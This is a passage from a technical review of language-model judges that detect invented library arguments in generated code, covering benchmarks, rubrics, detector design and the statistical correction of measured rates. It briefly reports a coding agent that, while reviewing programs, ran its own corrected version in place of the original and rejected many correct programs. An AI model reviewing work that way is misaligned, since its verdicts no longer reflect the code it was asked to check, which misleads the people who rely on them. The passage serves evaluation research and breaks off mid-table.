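Judging whole responses was meant to keep the judge from missing definitions, but in follow-up questions the judge can still miss those given earlier in the conversation. Fan and colleagues observe that coding conversations usually start with a broad request and then narrow to something like fixing one function. The published prompt has a place for only one response, so if the model calls a helper it wrote two answers earlier, the judge may not see the definition and may conclude that the function doesn't exist.

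### How Fan and colleagues validated it

The paper calls its automatic judge reliable, but the evidence is for the judge that checks one claim at a time. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. They decided separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
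|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's claim judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's web-search judge with the students' consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |

For legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of them on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. The reviewer was asked whether the judge's outcome was right, which probably led to more agreement than if the reviewer had labelled the claims from scratch.

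The paper reports no comparison with human labels for the coding judge. Of the judges in the table, OpenAI's is the most similar in design, because the model also does the searching. But checking a quotation in a research paper is quite different from checking a parameter list.

When the judge in the legal review was wrong about whether a source existed, the most common reason was that the search had not returned enough evidence. In one case the judge found a real court decision but marked the citation as wrong because it could not confirm the decision's page numbers in the printed reports. A coding judge could similarly reject a real parameter of a little-known Elixir library, whose documentation may be harder to find than Python's.

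### A judge inside a review system

HalluHard uses its judge to measure models, while *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one as part of a system for repairing programs. The system translates generated Python into structured English so that people who can't program can check whether the code does what they wanted. Fixed rules handle most of the translation, including loops and conditions.

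Library calls are an exception because a fixed rule would leave in names that a non-programmer couldn't understand. Instead, a language model describes each call in a short phrase, using its own knowledge and any available docstrings (descriptions that programmers write inside functions). If the phrase is wrong, the user may approve something the program does not do.

The system then checks library calls at two points, with different questions:

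- Before the user reviews the program, a model compares each call with the part of the request it is meant to fulfil. It receives the function's docstring and those of the three most similar functions in a growing collection. If several functions would fit and the request doesn't settle which one is right, the system asks the user.
- After the user approves the English version, another check by a model looks for violations of the library's own rules. These include limits on arguments and return values, and steps that must come before or after a call, such as opening and closing a connection.

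The early check concerns real functions that do the wrong job. The later one, which Yuan and colleagues call the API verifier, covers requirements such as the order of calls. Neither check is mainly about parameter names. If the API verifier finds a problem, the system sends the program back for repair.

They did not leave this to users because some failures were not visible in the English version. In their study of failed programs, these made up 35 of 191 failures from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 34 of 203 from Claude Opus 4.7. These failures typically involved things like the choice of function, the meaning of an argument or the handling of a return value.

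The paper is inconsistent about what performs the later check. Its overview says library calls are checked by bounded model checking, a technique that searches a program's possible executions, up to some limit, for one that breaks a stated property. The detailed description says a language model checks the calls, and the model checker handles only properties such as "the output is sorted". The difference matters because a language model gives only an opinion, while a model checker that finds a fault can supply an input that triggers it.

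Yuan and colleagues tested the system without its collection of docstrings on 148 difficult tasks that use libraries. The share of tasks solved fell from 91.9% to 85.1% with GPT-5.4 (ten tasks) and from 66.2% to 58.8% with DeepSeek (eleven tasks). This suggests that the documentation helped, but they did not measure the API verifier by itself, so the results don't show how often its verdicts on calls were right.

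### Marking the unsupported words

A verdict on a whole response tells a programmer that something is wrong but not where. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a detector to mark the exact characters that the evidence does not support. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, it should mark only `set_active_device`, since the rest of the call is fine. (The real PyTorch function is `set_device`.)

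The detector is a small language model with two billion parameters. It receives the user's request, the evidence and the answer, and returns a list of faulty passages. For HalluHard's example the output might be:

```json
{"hallucinated_spans": [
  {"text": "ignore_comments",
   "category": "fabricated_reference",
   "subcategory": "identifier"}
]}
```

A "fabricated reference" is an invented name, such as a method, attribute or keyword argument. The other two categories are contradictions, such as a wrong value, and unsupported additions, such as behaviour the user did not request.

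To get training examples with exact labels, Kovács and colleagues started from real fixes to open-source Python projects. They had another model propose small replacements, such as a made-up keyword in place of a real one, and a program applied the replacements and recorded their positions. They made 18,524 code examples, about half of them with an error. Roughly a quarter of the faulty examples contain fabricated references.

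The detector's instructions define a fabricated reference as a name that is absent from the context, so a correct call to a real function looks invented if the context omits that function's definition. The researchers therefore add definitions from the project's own files, taken from the same point in its history as the fix. For outside libraries, they look up each imported name in Context7, an index of library documentation, and add the signatures it returns. The paper does not describe matching those signatures to the version the project used, so code that was correct when written could conflict with newer documentation.

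This design is poorly suited to two kinds of faulty call. The first is a missing required argument, which leaves no characters to mark, so the detector would have to mark the function's name or the whole call instead. The second is a parameter name borrowed from another function, such as `suffixes` in `pd.DataFrame`, which belongs to a different pandas function. When making the training data, the researchers discarded any invented name that already appeared in the evidence. This avoids mislabelled examples, but it leaves the detector with little training on borrowed names. To catch them, it has to learn which function a parameter belongs to as well as whether the name appears anywhere.

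Scoring by characters also penalizes a detector for marking more text than the correct label covers. Suppose the correct label is the 15-character `ignore_comments`. A detector that marks `ignore_comments=True` has perfect recall but a precision of 75%, because 5 of its 20 characters are outside the label. One that marks the whole call, `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, has a precision of 43%. General-purpose models given much the same instructions had far lower precision than the trained detector, mostly because they marked correct new code as unsupported.

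### One call through a rubric

Evaluators can make a judge's reasoning easier to check by splitting it into small questions. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has its judge fill in a rubric and leaves the final decision to ordinary code, because it considers models better at guided summaries than at complex reasoning. The rubric is for hallucinations in general, but the approach suits library calls well because the final decision follows fixed rules.

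The table shows how a judge might fill in a rubric of this kind for HalluHard's example, `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, in an imagined project that uses Python 3.13:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which function does the call run? | `json.loads` | The file contains `import json` |
| Which version applies? | Python 3.13 | The project's settings |
| Does the page cover that function and version? | Yes | The version number on the page |
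| Is a required argument missing? | No | The only one is `s`, which the call supplies |
| Which keywords are not in the signature? | `ignore_comments` | The signature |
| Does the function take extra keywords? | Yes | The signature ends in `**kw` |
| Does the code that receives them accept this one? | No | `JSONDecoder` has no such parameter |

The last two questions matter because the signature alone doesn't show whether this call is valid. `loads` accepts any keyword and passes the extra ones to a class that decodes the text. According to the comments in a copy of Python's source code on remotebranch.eu, that class is `JSONDecoder` unless the `cls` argument specifies another. `JSONDecoder` rejects `ignore_comments`, so the call fails.

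A short function can turn the answers into a verdict:

```python
def verdict(r):
    if not (r.function_known and r.version_known and r.page_matches):
        return "cannot be verified"
    if r.missing_required:
        return "missing argument"
    if not r.unlisted_keywords:
        return "accepted"
    if not r.takes_extra_keywords:
        return "invented argument"
    if r.receiver_accepts is None:  # the judge could not find out
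        return "cannot be verified"
    return "accepted" if r.receiver_accepts else "invented argument"
```

Here the result is "invented argument". Small changes to the call lead to other verdicts:

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `json.loads(s)` | Accepted | Every other argument is optional |
| `json.loads(s, strict=False)` | Accepted | `JSONDecoder` has a `strict` parameter |
| `json.loads(s, cls=ProjectDecoder, ignore_comments=True)` | Cannot be verified | `ProjectDecoder` is in a file that the judge cannot see |

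In the last row, the project may have written its own decoder to skip comments, so a judge restricted to true or false would have to guess. A "cannot be verified" verdict also lets the evaluator see what is missing, in this case the file that defines `ProjectDecoder`.

The rubric covers only argument names and missing arguments. A judge that is meant to catch wrong values or unsuitable functions needs more questions.

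### How the wrong page produces the wrong verdict

The fixed rules are only as reliable as the answers they receive, and an outdated page can make those answers wrong. For `json.loads(s, encoding="utf-8")`, older documentation listed `encoding` in the signature and described it as ignored and deprecated. A later edit, Python's *emit DeprecationWarning when json.loads(encoding=...) is used*, took it out of the signature and added a notice that Python 3.9 would remove the argument.

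A judge that finds the older page will see `encoding` listed and accept the call, but the call fails in Python 3.9 and later. ammar2 (2020) posted the resulting error on Python's bug tracker: `__init__() got an unexpected keyword argument 'encoding'`. The error names `__init__`, which sets up the decoder, instead of `loads`.

A judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the project still uses Python 3.8, the call works, but a judge that reads only a current signature may report an invented argument. The documentation for 3.9 includes a note that the argument has been removed, as another copied change on remotebranch.eu shows. A judge that reads the note and knows the project's version can give the right verdict and explain that the name is out of date rather than made up. The rubric therefore puts the question about the version before the question about the arguments.

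A missing `**kw` causes a different error. Suppose that the evaluator gives the judge a shortened signature:

```python
json.loads(s, *, cls=None, object_hook=None, parse_float=None)
```

Cutting `**kw` from the signature to save space would make the judge reject `json.loads(s, strict=False)`, because `strict` is not listed and the function no longer seems to take extra keywords. The call is valid, and `strict=False` tells the decoder to allow characters such as tabs inside strings. With `**kw` restored, the judge follows the rubric to the documentation for `JSONDecoder`, where it finds `strict`.

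Once `**kw` is restored to the signature, the judge also needs the name of whatever receives the extra keywords, or a way to look it up. Otherwise it could treat any keyword as valid and accept `ignore_comments` as well.

### From verdicts to a score

The evaluator must decide how to score calls that the judge marks "cannot be verified". Suppose a judge checks 20 calls, accepts 15, finds invented arguments in 2 and cannot verify 3. The error rate is 12% if the evaluator leaves out the unverified calls, 10% if they count as correct and 25% if they count as errors. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate any of these rates and see whether a low error rate comes from good code or from a judge that could check very little.

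Scoring whole responses, as HalluHard does for code, magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct calls, and its mistakes are independent, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of flagging a response with 20 correct calls, compared with about 5% for a response with five. A model that writes longer programs would therefore look worse even if every call it wrote were valid.

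## How accurate are language-model judges on API usage?

Two of the studies discussed earlier used a language-model judge as a baseline for their static tools. The judge raised too many false alarms in one study and missed most of the errors in the other. Stronger models score much better on a newer benchmark built to test judges on invented names.

### False alarms on Android code

Tileria and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on the same Android answers they had used to test the Hallucination Inspector. For each of the 51 tasks, the prompt contained the old code, the model-generated rewrite, and the signatures of the old and new functions. The judge had to report any hallucination and explain it. A detection counted only if the explanation matched what the human annotators had found.

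| Code written by | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 8 | 8 |
| Codestral | 0.50 | 0.56 | 10 | 8 |

Half of the judge's flags on Codestral's code were wrong, whereas the Inspector raised no false alarms on either model's code.

These figures do not quite match the paper's totals. For Qwen2.5, 8 misses and a recall of 0.67 imply 24 real cases, of which the judge found 16. The same calculation for Codestral gives 18 real cases, of which the judge found 10. But the paper's first table lists 26 and 21, and the paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps the count excludes answers that the judge flagged for the wrong reason. If the missing cases count as misses, recall falls to 62% for Qwen2.5 and 48% for Codestral.

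Because the code is in Java, the test covers invented methods and constants but not invented keyword arguments.

### Missed errors in Python programs

Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini a looser question. The prompt contained a program, the instruction "Tell me if this code will execute", and a request for a yes-or-no answer with one line of explanation. It did not mention libraries or invented names. The table shows how many of the programs with an "imaginary feature" o3-mini predicted would fail.

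| Code written by | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 13% | 47% |
| Granite 3B | 68% | 34% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 2% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude 3 | 29% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

The judge did best on code from the two smallest models and much worse on code from the larger ones, probably because stronger models make errors that look more plausible. On DS-1000, Pyright did better on the larger models' code and caught most of their imaginary features.

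The question put to the judge may explain some of the misses. A file that only defines a function, like most BigCodeBench answers, does execute, so "yes" can be literally correct even if the function fails when called. Many of the failures on Odex and BigCodeBench also came from unclear tasks or faulty tests, and the judge could not see the tests.

On BigCodeBench, 56% to 64% of o3-mini's warnings about the three larger models' programs were correct, nearly twice Pyright's precision on the same programs. On average, o3-mini took about four seconds per program, longer than any of the static tools.

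The paper gives one program as an example of a wrong "yes". The program draws two charts side by side and sets their relative widths with `gridspec_kw={'width_ratios': [3, 1]}`. This is a standard method in Matplotlib, and the program's other calls also look valid, so it is unclear what the judge should have flagged.

### Delulu: one wrong element at a time

The best controlled evidence comes from Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *DELULU*, a benchmark of 1,951 cases in seven programming languages. Each case starts from real code on GitHub with a short piece removed. There are two candidates for the gap: the original piece and a copy with one element made wrong. The wrong element is an import, a method name, a variable that nothing defines, or a parameter, which the paper defines as a keyword argument that does not exist. In the paper's example of a parameter error, a program describes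 a database column with the SQLAlchemy library:

```python
sa.column('service', sa.String)                  # original
sa.column('service', sa.String, nullable=False)  # with an invented argument
```

The second call fails because `column` has no `nullable` parameter. The parameter seems plausible because SQLAlchemy's `Column`, with a capital C, has one.

The two versions are otherwise identical, so a judge cannot succeed by noticing that one program is generally worse. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the wrong versions and told it to keep the invented names plausible. They then ran both versions in a container with the necessary libraries installed. The original had to run without errors, and the altered version had to fail with the error type for its category, which was a `TypeError` for parameters. Three human experts reviewed the 1,957 cases that passed. They rejected 6 and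 edited 207, and the researchers ran the edited cases again.

To test a judge, the researchers showed it each version separately, with the surrounding code but no documentation. The judge reasoned in writing and then accepted or rejected the version. It scored a point only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy, so rejecting everything would score zero and guessing at random would score 25%.

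| Judge | Original accepted, all categories | Altered copy rejected, all categories | Both correct, parameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.4% | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.9% | 80.3% | 63.5% |
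| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 46.1% |

The best judge got nine in ten parameter cases right from memory alone. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so current ones may well do better. The two judges in the earlier studies were small or early models, and the gap between the top and bottom of this table suggests that their results are a poor guide to the accuracy of the best judges.

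Results in the other categories support the idea that memory limits the judges' accuracy. Every judge did best or nearly best on undefined variables, which it could check by reading the surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.1% on undefined variables and 83.4% on imports, which require knowing what a package contains.

The published parameter score mostly measures something other than Python keyword arguments. Only 22 of the 435 parameter cases are in Python, so one case changes the Python score by 4.5 percentage points. Erfanian and colleagues explain that few Python calls failed cleanly because many Python functions accept any keyword. Another 82 cases are in C#, which also has keyword arguments. Java, Go, Rust, C++ and TypeScript do not have them in this form, and the paper's definition does not make clear what counts as an invented parameter in those languages.

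The categories also overlap. In the paper's example of an invented method, the altered code calls `endpoint` instead of `route` and fails with `endpoint() got an unexpected keyword argument 'defaults'`. The method evidently exists, since Python checked its arguments. Under the paper's rule, a call to an invented method should raise an `AttributeError`.

### The effect of choosing cases that fool judges

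Delulu's cases are harder than average by design. Before running any code, Erfanian and colleagues showed each candidate pair to four judges: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7. They gave each pair a difficulty score:

*d* = (judges that accepted the altered version) + ½ × (judges that rejected the original)

The researchers kept a pair only if *d* was at least 1, meaning that at least one judge had accepted the error or at least two had rejected correct code. About 58% of first-round candidates passed. The researchers also searched for more code resembling the pairs that had fooled judges, and repeated the process over three rounds.

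A judge's score on Delulu is therefore lower than it would be on a random sample of similar errors. The size of this gap can be roughly estimated for GPT-5.2-Codex, which both helped select the cases and was tested on them. It had rejected the altered version in every discarded pair, because any pair whose altered version it accepted was kept. On the released cases, it missed 8.8% of the errors. If those cases were typical of the 58% that passed selection, it would have missed about 5% of the errors in the whole pool.

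The filter also counts an accepted error twice as heavily as a rejected original, which may partly explain why the stronger judges miss errors on Delulu more often than they raise false alarms. The filter also puts the OpenAI models at some disadvantage against Anthropic's, because three of the four selectors came from OpenAI and none from Anthropic.

Unreliable labels can affect a judge's measured accuracy more than case selection does. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 65% on the first, unselected round of parameter cases, whose labels nobody had checked. It scored 87.2% on the released cases, which were supposed to be harder. The two sets differ in other ways, since the released set contains only programs that can run as a single file, but the most likely explanation is that many of the "invented" arguments in the first set were valid and the judge lost points for accepting them.

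### Judges of code in general

Studies of whether code meets a written requirement have found the opposite problem, that judges tend to reject good code. The newest, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, as reviewers of short Python and Java functions. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs but rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Individual models rejected between 1.9% and 24.8% of the correct programs.

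Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs and found 79 with real defects. With corrected labels, the judges rejected only 3.7% of correct programs. This figure may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected. In one of the original benchmarks, the test file defined its checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed.

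Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which found that judges reject more correct code when the prompt also asks them to explain the fault and fix it. Farrag calculated that the average false rejection rate in the original study rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. With the newer models, it rose from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% with corrected labels. An evaluator who needs only a verdict on a library call can avoid the extra false rejections by not asking for a repair.

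*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of chip-design code, using 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules. The judges rejected correct code 325 times and missed faults 59 times. One recurring reason was that they rejected legal features of the language or misapplied its rules, which resembles rejecting a real parameter in a library call.

| Study | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
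|---|---|---|
| Farrag, six models, verdict only | 10.6% (3.7% with corrected labels) | 1.0% |
| Mahmud, range across 12 models | 2–59% | 0–26% |
| Jin and Chen, five older models, verdict only | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Erfanian and colleagues, range across eight models | 1–21% | 6–28% |

The Delulu judges missed more errors than Farrag's, even though most of them rarely rejected correct code. Selection explains some of the difference, and the kind of error may also contribute. A judge can find a faulty calculation by working through the code, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether `column` accepts `nullable`. Low miss rates in general code review are therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch invented arguments.

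Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight models as judges of Java and Python functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect functions as correct.

The wording of the prompt can change a judge's verdict on the same code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and added irrelevant cues to the prompt, such as a hint that one was a refined version. Many cues pushed the judges towards the option the cue favoured, which raised accuracy when that option was correct and lowered it otherwise. In the largest shift for a GPT-based judge, a distracting cue cut accuracy on a task about software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A prompt for checking library calls should therefore leave out who wrote the code and whether anyone has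 reviewed it.

Accuracy also depends on whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Mahmud found that three weaker judges became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they were told to trace the logic and write their reasoning first. When the verdict came first, some judges then contradicted it in their explanation. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because 93% to 94% of items received the same answer every time. Repetition removes random errors, but not errors caused by incorrect knowledge of a library.

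A judge can also flag a faulty module correctly but give the wrong reason. Mahmud had two other models check the judges' explanations for 1,309 correctly flagged modules, with a third model settling disagreements. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41% of them. Tileria and colleagues' stricter rule guards against this problem, which matters because a developer who follows a wrong explanation may change a valid argument and leave the invented one in place.

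### Do judges share the generator's false beliefs?

Models learn about libraries from much the same public code, so a judge might make the same mistake as the model that wrote the call and accept a nonexistent parameter. Tileria and colleagues suggest that this explains their judge's misses, but did not test it. Their judge came from a different company than either of the models that wrote the code.

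The o3-mini results give little support to the narrower idea that a judge tends to miss errors made by models from its own family. On DS-1000, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, caught 29% of the imaginary features in code from Anthropic's Claude 3, compared with 29% and 26% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If family mattered much, it should have done better on Claude's code. The result does not rule out that the judge misses errors common to models from all companies.

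Delulu does not settle the question either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to invent each name, so the errors do not show which mistakes the model makes by accident. Deliberate errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mahmud compared natural and inserted errors on the same 42 chip designs. Judges missed 28 of 504 faults that models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted by changing a single element. This may be because judges tend to make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the code, or because the code around a natural error was written to fit it. Either way, Delulu's scores may overstate how well judges catch accidental errors, even though its selection of hard cases lowers the scores.

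A judge can be wrong about a library. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a review comment in which a model objected to valid Java code because it assumed the wrong return type for a method in the standard Servlet library, which handles web requests. The human assessor concluded that the model had relied on an invented signature, possibly after confusing the method with the enclosing method.

Researchers could directly test whether a judge accepts invented names because it makes the same errors as the model that generated the code. They could have the judge write each call, then compare how often it accepts the invented names it also produced with how often it accepts other invented names. If so, the first rate should be much higher.

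### Whether documentation and tools correct the judge

Documentation should correct a judge's mistakes about parameters, but none of these studies compares the same judge with and without the relevant signature. Tileria and colleagues' judge was given signatures, but mostly not the ones it needed. In the audio example described earlier, the target function was `setAudioAttributes`, whose signature does not list the methods of `Builder`, where the error was. The judge's poor results therefore show that one signature is not enough to check a chain of calls, but not that a judge fails to use the right documentation when it has it.

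In the closest experiment with added evidence, Farrag ran the examples given in each requirement and showed the judge what the program returned. False rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points. With corrected labels, they fell by only 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Passing a few examples does not prove that a function is correct, so a judge may reasonably remain suspicious. An error message that names an unexpected keyword is much stronger evidence about a library call.

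Farrag also cites two studies with conflicting results. In one, by Guo and colleagues, five of six judges rejected fewer acceptable repairs when they saw official test results, and two of them then judged every repair correctly. In the other, by Zhan and colleagues, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

Tools help a judge only if it uses them on the code it is judging. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This could show that the correction worked, but not that the original was faulty. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the 143 labelled correct. For library calls, an evaluator could avoid this problem by running `bind` on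 the original call first and giving the judge the result.

### Why a plausible total can hide a bad judge

A benchmark usually reports the share of responses that the judge flags. GPT-5-mini flagged 20 of Codestral's 51 answers, close to the 18 real cases implied by GPT-5-mini's recall. Only 10 of those flags were right, but the total was still close because the 10 false alarms nearly offset the 8 misses.

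The judge's errors would not cancel for a better code-writing model. The outcome depends on the judge's recall, or sensitivity, and its specificity. It caught 10 of 18 faulty answers, a recall of 55.6%, and left alone 23 of 33 clean answers, a specificity of 69.7%. It wrongly flagged the other 30.3% of clean answers.

Let *e* be the true share of hallucinated answers, *r* the judge's recall and *s* its specificity. The judge flags a share *r* of the hallucinated answers and a share 1 − *s* of the clean ones, so the measured rate *m* is:

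*m* = *r* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*)

For a model that hallucinates in 5% of cases, this gives 0.556 × 0.05 + 0.303 × 0.95 = 0.316. The judge would report a rate of about 32%, more than six times the true figure, and only about one flag in eleven would be right. (If Codestral's code contained 21 real cases, as the paper's first table has it, the reported rate would be 34%.)

The table compares this judge with one that has Claude Opus 4.5's overall error rates on Delulu.

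| True rate | Measured by GPT-5-mini | Its flags that are right | Measured by Claude Opus 4.5 | Its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32% | 9% | 6% | 73% |
| 10% | 33% | 17% | 11% | 85% |
| 35% | 39% | 50% | 34% | 97% |
| 70% | 48% | 81% | 66% | 99% |

With the weaker judge, a model that halved its hallucination rate from 10% to 5% would improve its score by only about one percentage point. The measured and true rates agree at 41%, where false alarms and misses balance. Codestral's true rate of 35% happened to be near that point.

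As with static tools, precision falls when errors are rare. Erfanian and colleagues report 98% precision for Claude Opus 4.5, but half of the code they showed it was faulty. If only 5% were faulty, precision would be 73%, as the table shows. Farrag makes a similar projection for general code review. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, the judges would catch 9.9 of them and wrongly reject 3.3 of the 90 correct ones.

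### Correcting a measured rate

If the judge's recall and specificity are known, solving the equation above for *e* recovers the true rate:

*e* = (*m* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)

In the example, (0.316 + 0.697 − 1) ÷ (0.556 + 0.697 − 1) corrects the measured 32% back to 5%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from 1978 work on imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

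*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that looked for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers. On a sample with known answers, the judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so a measured rate of 10% would become (0.10 − 0.032) ÷ 0.839, or about 8%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero if the measured rate fell below 3.2%, because false alarms alone could produce a rate that low.

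An evaluator has to estimate recall and specificity from a sample with known answers, and small errors in those estimates can make the correction badly wrong. The denominator, *r* + *s* − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Errors grow as the denominator shrinks, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For GPT-5-mini on Codestral's code it is only 0.25, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by four.

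Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. In the notation used here, with *n* answers to score and a labelled sample of *n*₀ clean and *n*₁ hallucinated ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₀ + *e*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)²

If an evaluator used Tileria and colleagues' 33 clean and 18 hallucinated answers as the labelled sample and had unlimited new answers to score, the first term would disappear, but the standard error would still be about 30 percentage points. A corrected rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 64%, which is too wide to be useful. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity term. When errors are rare, the evaluator should therefore put most of the labelling effort into clean answers, to measure how often the judge raises false alarms.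 Lee and colleagues' method starts with about ten labelled examples of each kind and uses them to calculate how to divide the remaining labelling effort.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same recall and specificity on the new code as on the labelled sample, though the share of errors can differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that using one labelled sample for several models can bias the comparison between them.

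On BigCodeBench, the reported precision and recall of o3-mini as a judge imply that it flagged about 4% of GPT-4's programs, although 20% of them crashed. On Gemma's programs, its recall was 43% and its specificity about 90%. If an evaluator used the Gemma values to correct GPT-4's score, the estimated crash rate would be minus 18%, which would have to be reported as zero. Each code-writing model therefore needs its own labelled sample, or at least a check that the judge's error rates are the same on its code.

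For invented arguments, `bind` can supply many of the labels without human work, but only where a reliable signature exists. Evaluators mostly need a judge for calls without one. The judge may well be less accurate on those calls, since libraries without good signatures are often little used and rarely appear in models' training data.

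## How often do models invent arguments, and why?

Few studies count invented arguments separately. Most published rates cover all of a model's mistakes with libraries, and they vary enormously with the task.

### Whole responses from recent models

HalluHard, whose judge searches the web and fails a whole response for a single fault, covers models released up to December 2025. Fan and colleagues found these shares of coding responses with at least one hallucination:

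| Model | All four languages | Python only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 32.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 36.8% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 74.6% | 59.7% |

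Web search halved GPT-5.2's rate. Claude's rate rose by 3.3 percentage points with search, which is about 20 of 600 responses and could easily be chance. Reasoning before answering lowered the overall rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 but raised their rates in Python. One possible explanation is that models write longer answers when they reason, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

These rates also cover errors other than invented arguments. Even the most common kind of error, faulty function calls, includes calls to nonexistent functions.

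Dasu and colleagues found much lower rates on the solvable requests they used as controls in their September 2026 study of 17 open-weight models. About 5% of responses to these requests contained something invented, with individual models ranging from 0% to 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented nothing in its 91 responses, although two-thirds of its coding responses failed on HalluHard. The two studies used different judges and different tasks. HalluHard's opening questions include requests for five Scala libraries that do an unusual job, while a typical control is a request for a short example using a real, named package. The rate on one kind of request therefore predicts little about the rate on the other.

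### Rates for arguments alone

The best recent figures for invented arguments are Cipollone and colleagues' for GPT-5.5. When the model completed calls in real code, 2.4% to 5.0% of the parameters it wrote, depending on the library, did not exist in any version the study covered. If each call has three parameters and errors are independent, 7% to 14% of calls would contain at least one invented parameter. Errors probably cluster in certain calls, which would make the true share lower.

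Those percentages are for functions that changed between versions, which are harder than average but not unusual. In each library, between 33% and 71% of functions and other items changed, appeared or disappeared during the period covered. GPT-5.5 also had to rely on memory, so a coding assistant that can look things up should do better.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) also separately counts arguments that a service does not accept. In one of its two set-ups, the prompt already contains the correct web address and request type, so the model only has to write the arguments. Unlike most studies, this separates errors in the arguments themselves from errors caused by choosing the wrong operation.

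Coding agents that run the programs they write should leave few invented arguments in the finished code, but the Bolo results are not enough to confirm this. After Li and colleagues removed the programs that their checker flagged, the agent still had a runnable program for 88.5% of the models outside the standard interface. The remaining 11.5% include several kinds of failure, so the rate of invented arguments can't be calculated from them. None of the studies discussed here measures invented arguments in code from the strongest models of late 2026.

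### A headline rate with the wrong denominator

The range quoted in the first section for nonexistent library features, 8.1% to 40% of responses, comes from the abstract of the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues. The 8.1% matches GPT-4's result on DS-1000 in a table about repairing code, but that table gives percentages of failed programs, not of all responses. The abstract's 40% also differs from the highest figure in the table's rows for unrepaired code, which is 44.9%.

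Another table does give shares of all responses, but only for the three small models. Those range from 5.4% to 22.2%. For the larger models, the share can be estimated by multiplying two published figures, as here for BigCodeBench:

| Model | Programs that failed to run | Failures with an "imaginary feature" | Calculated share of all programs | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
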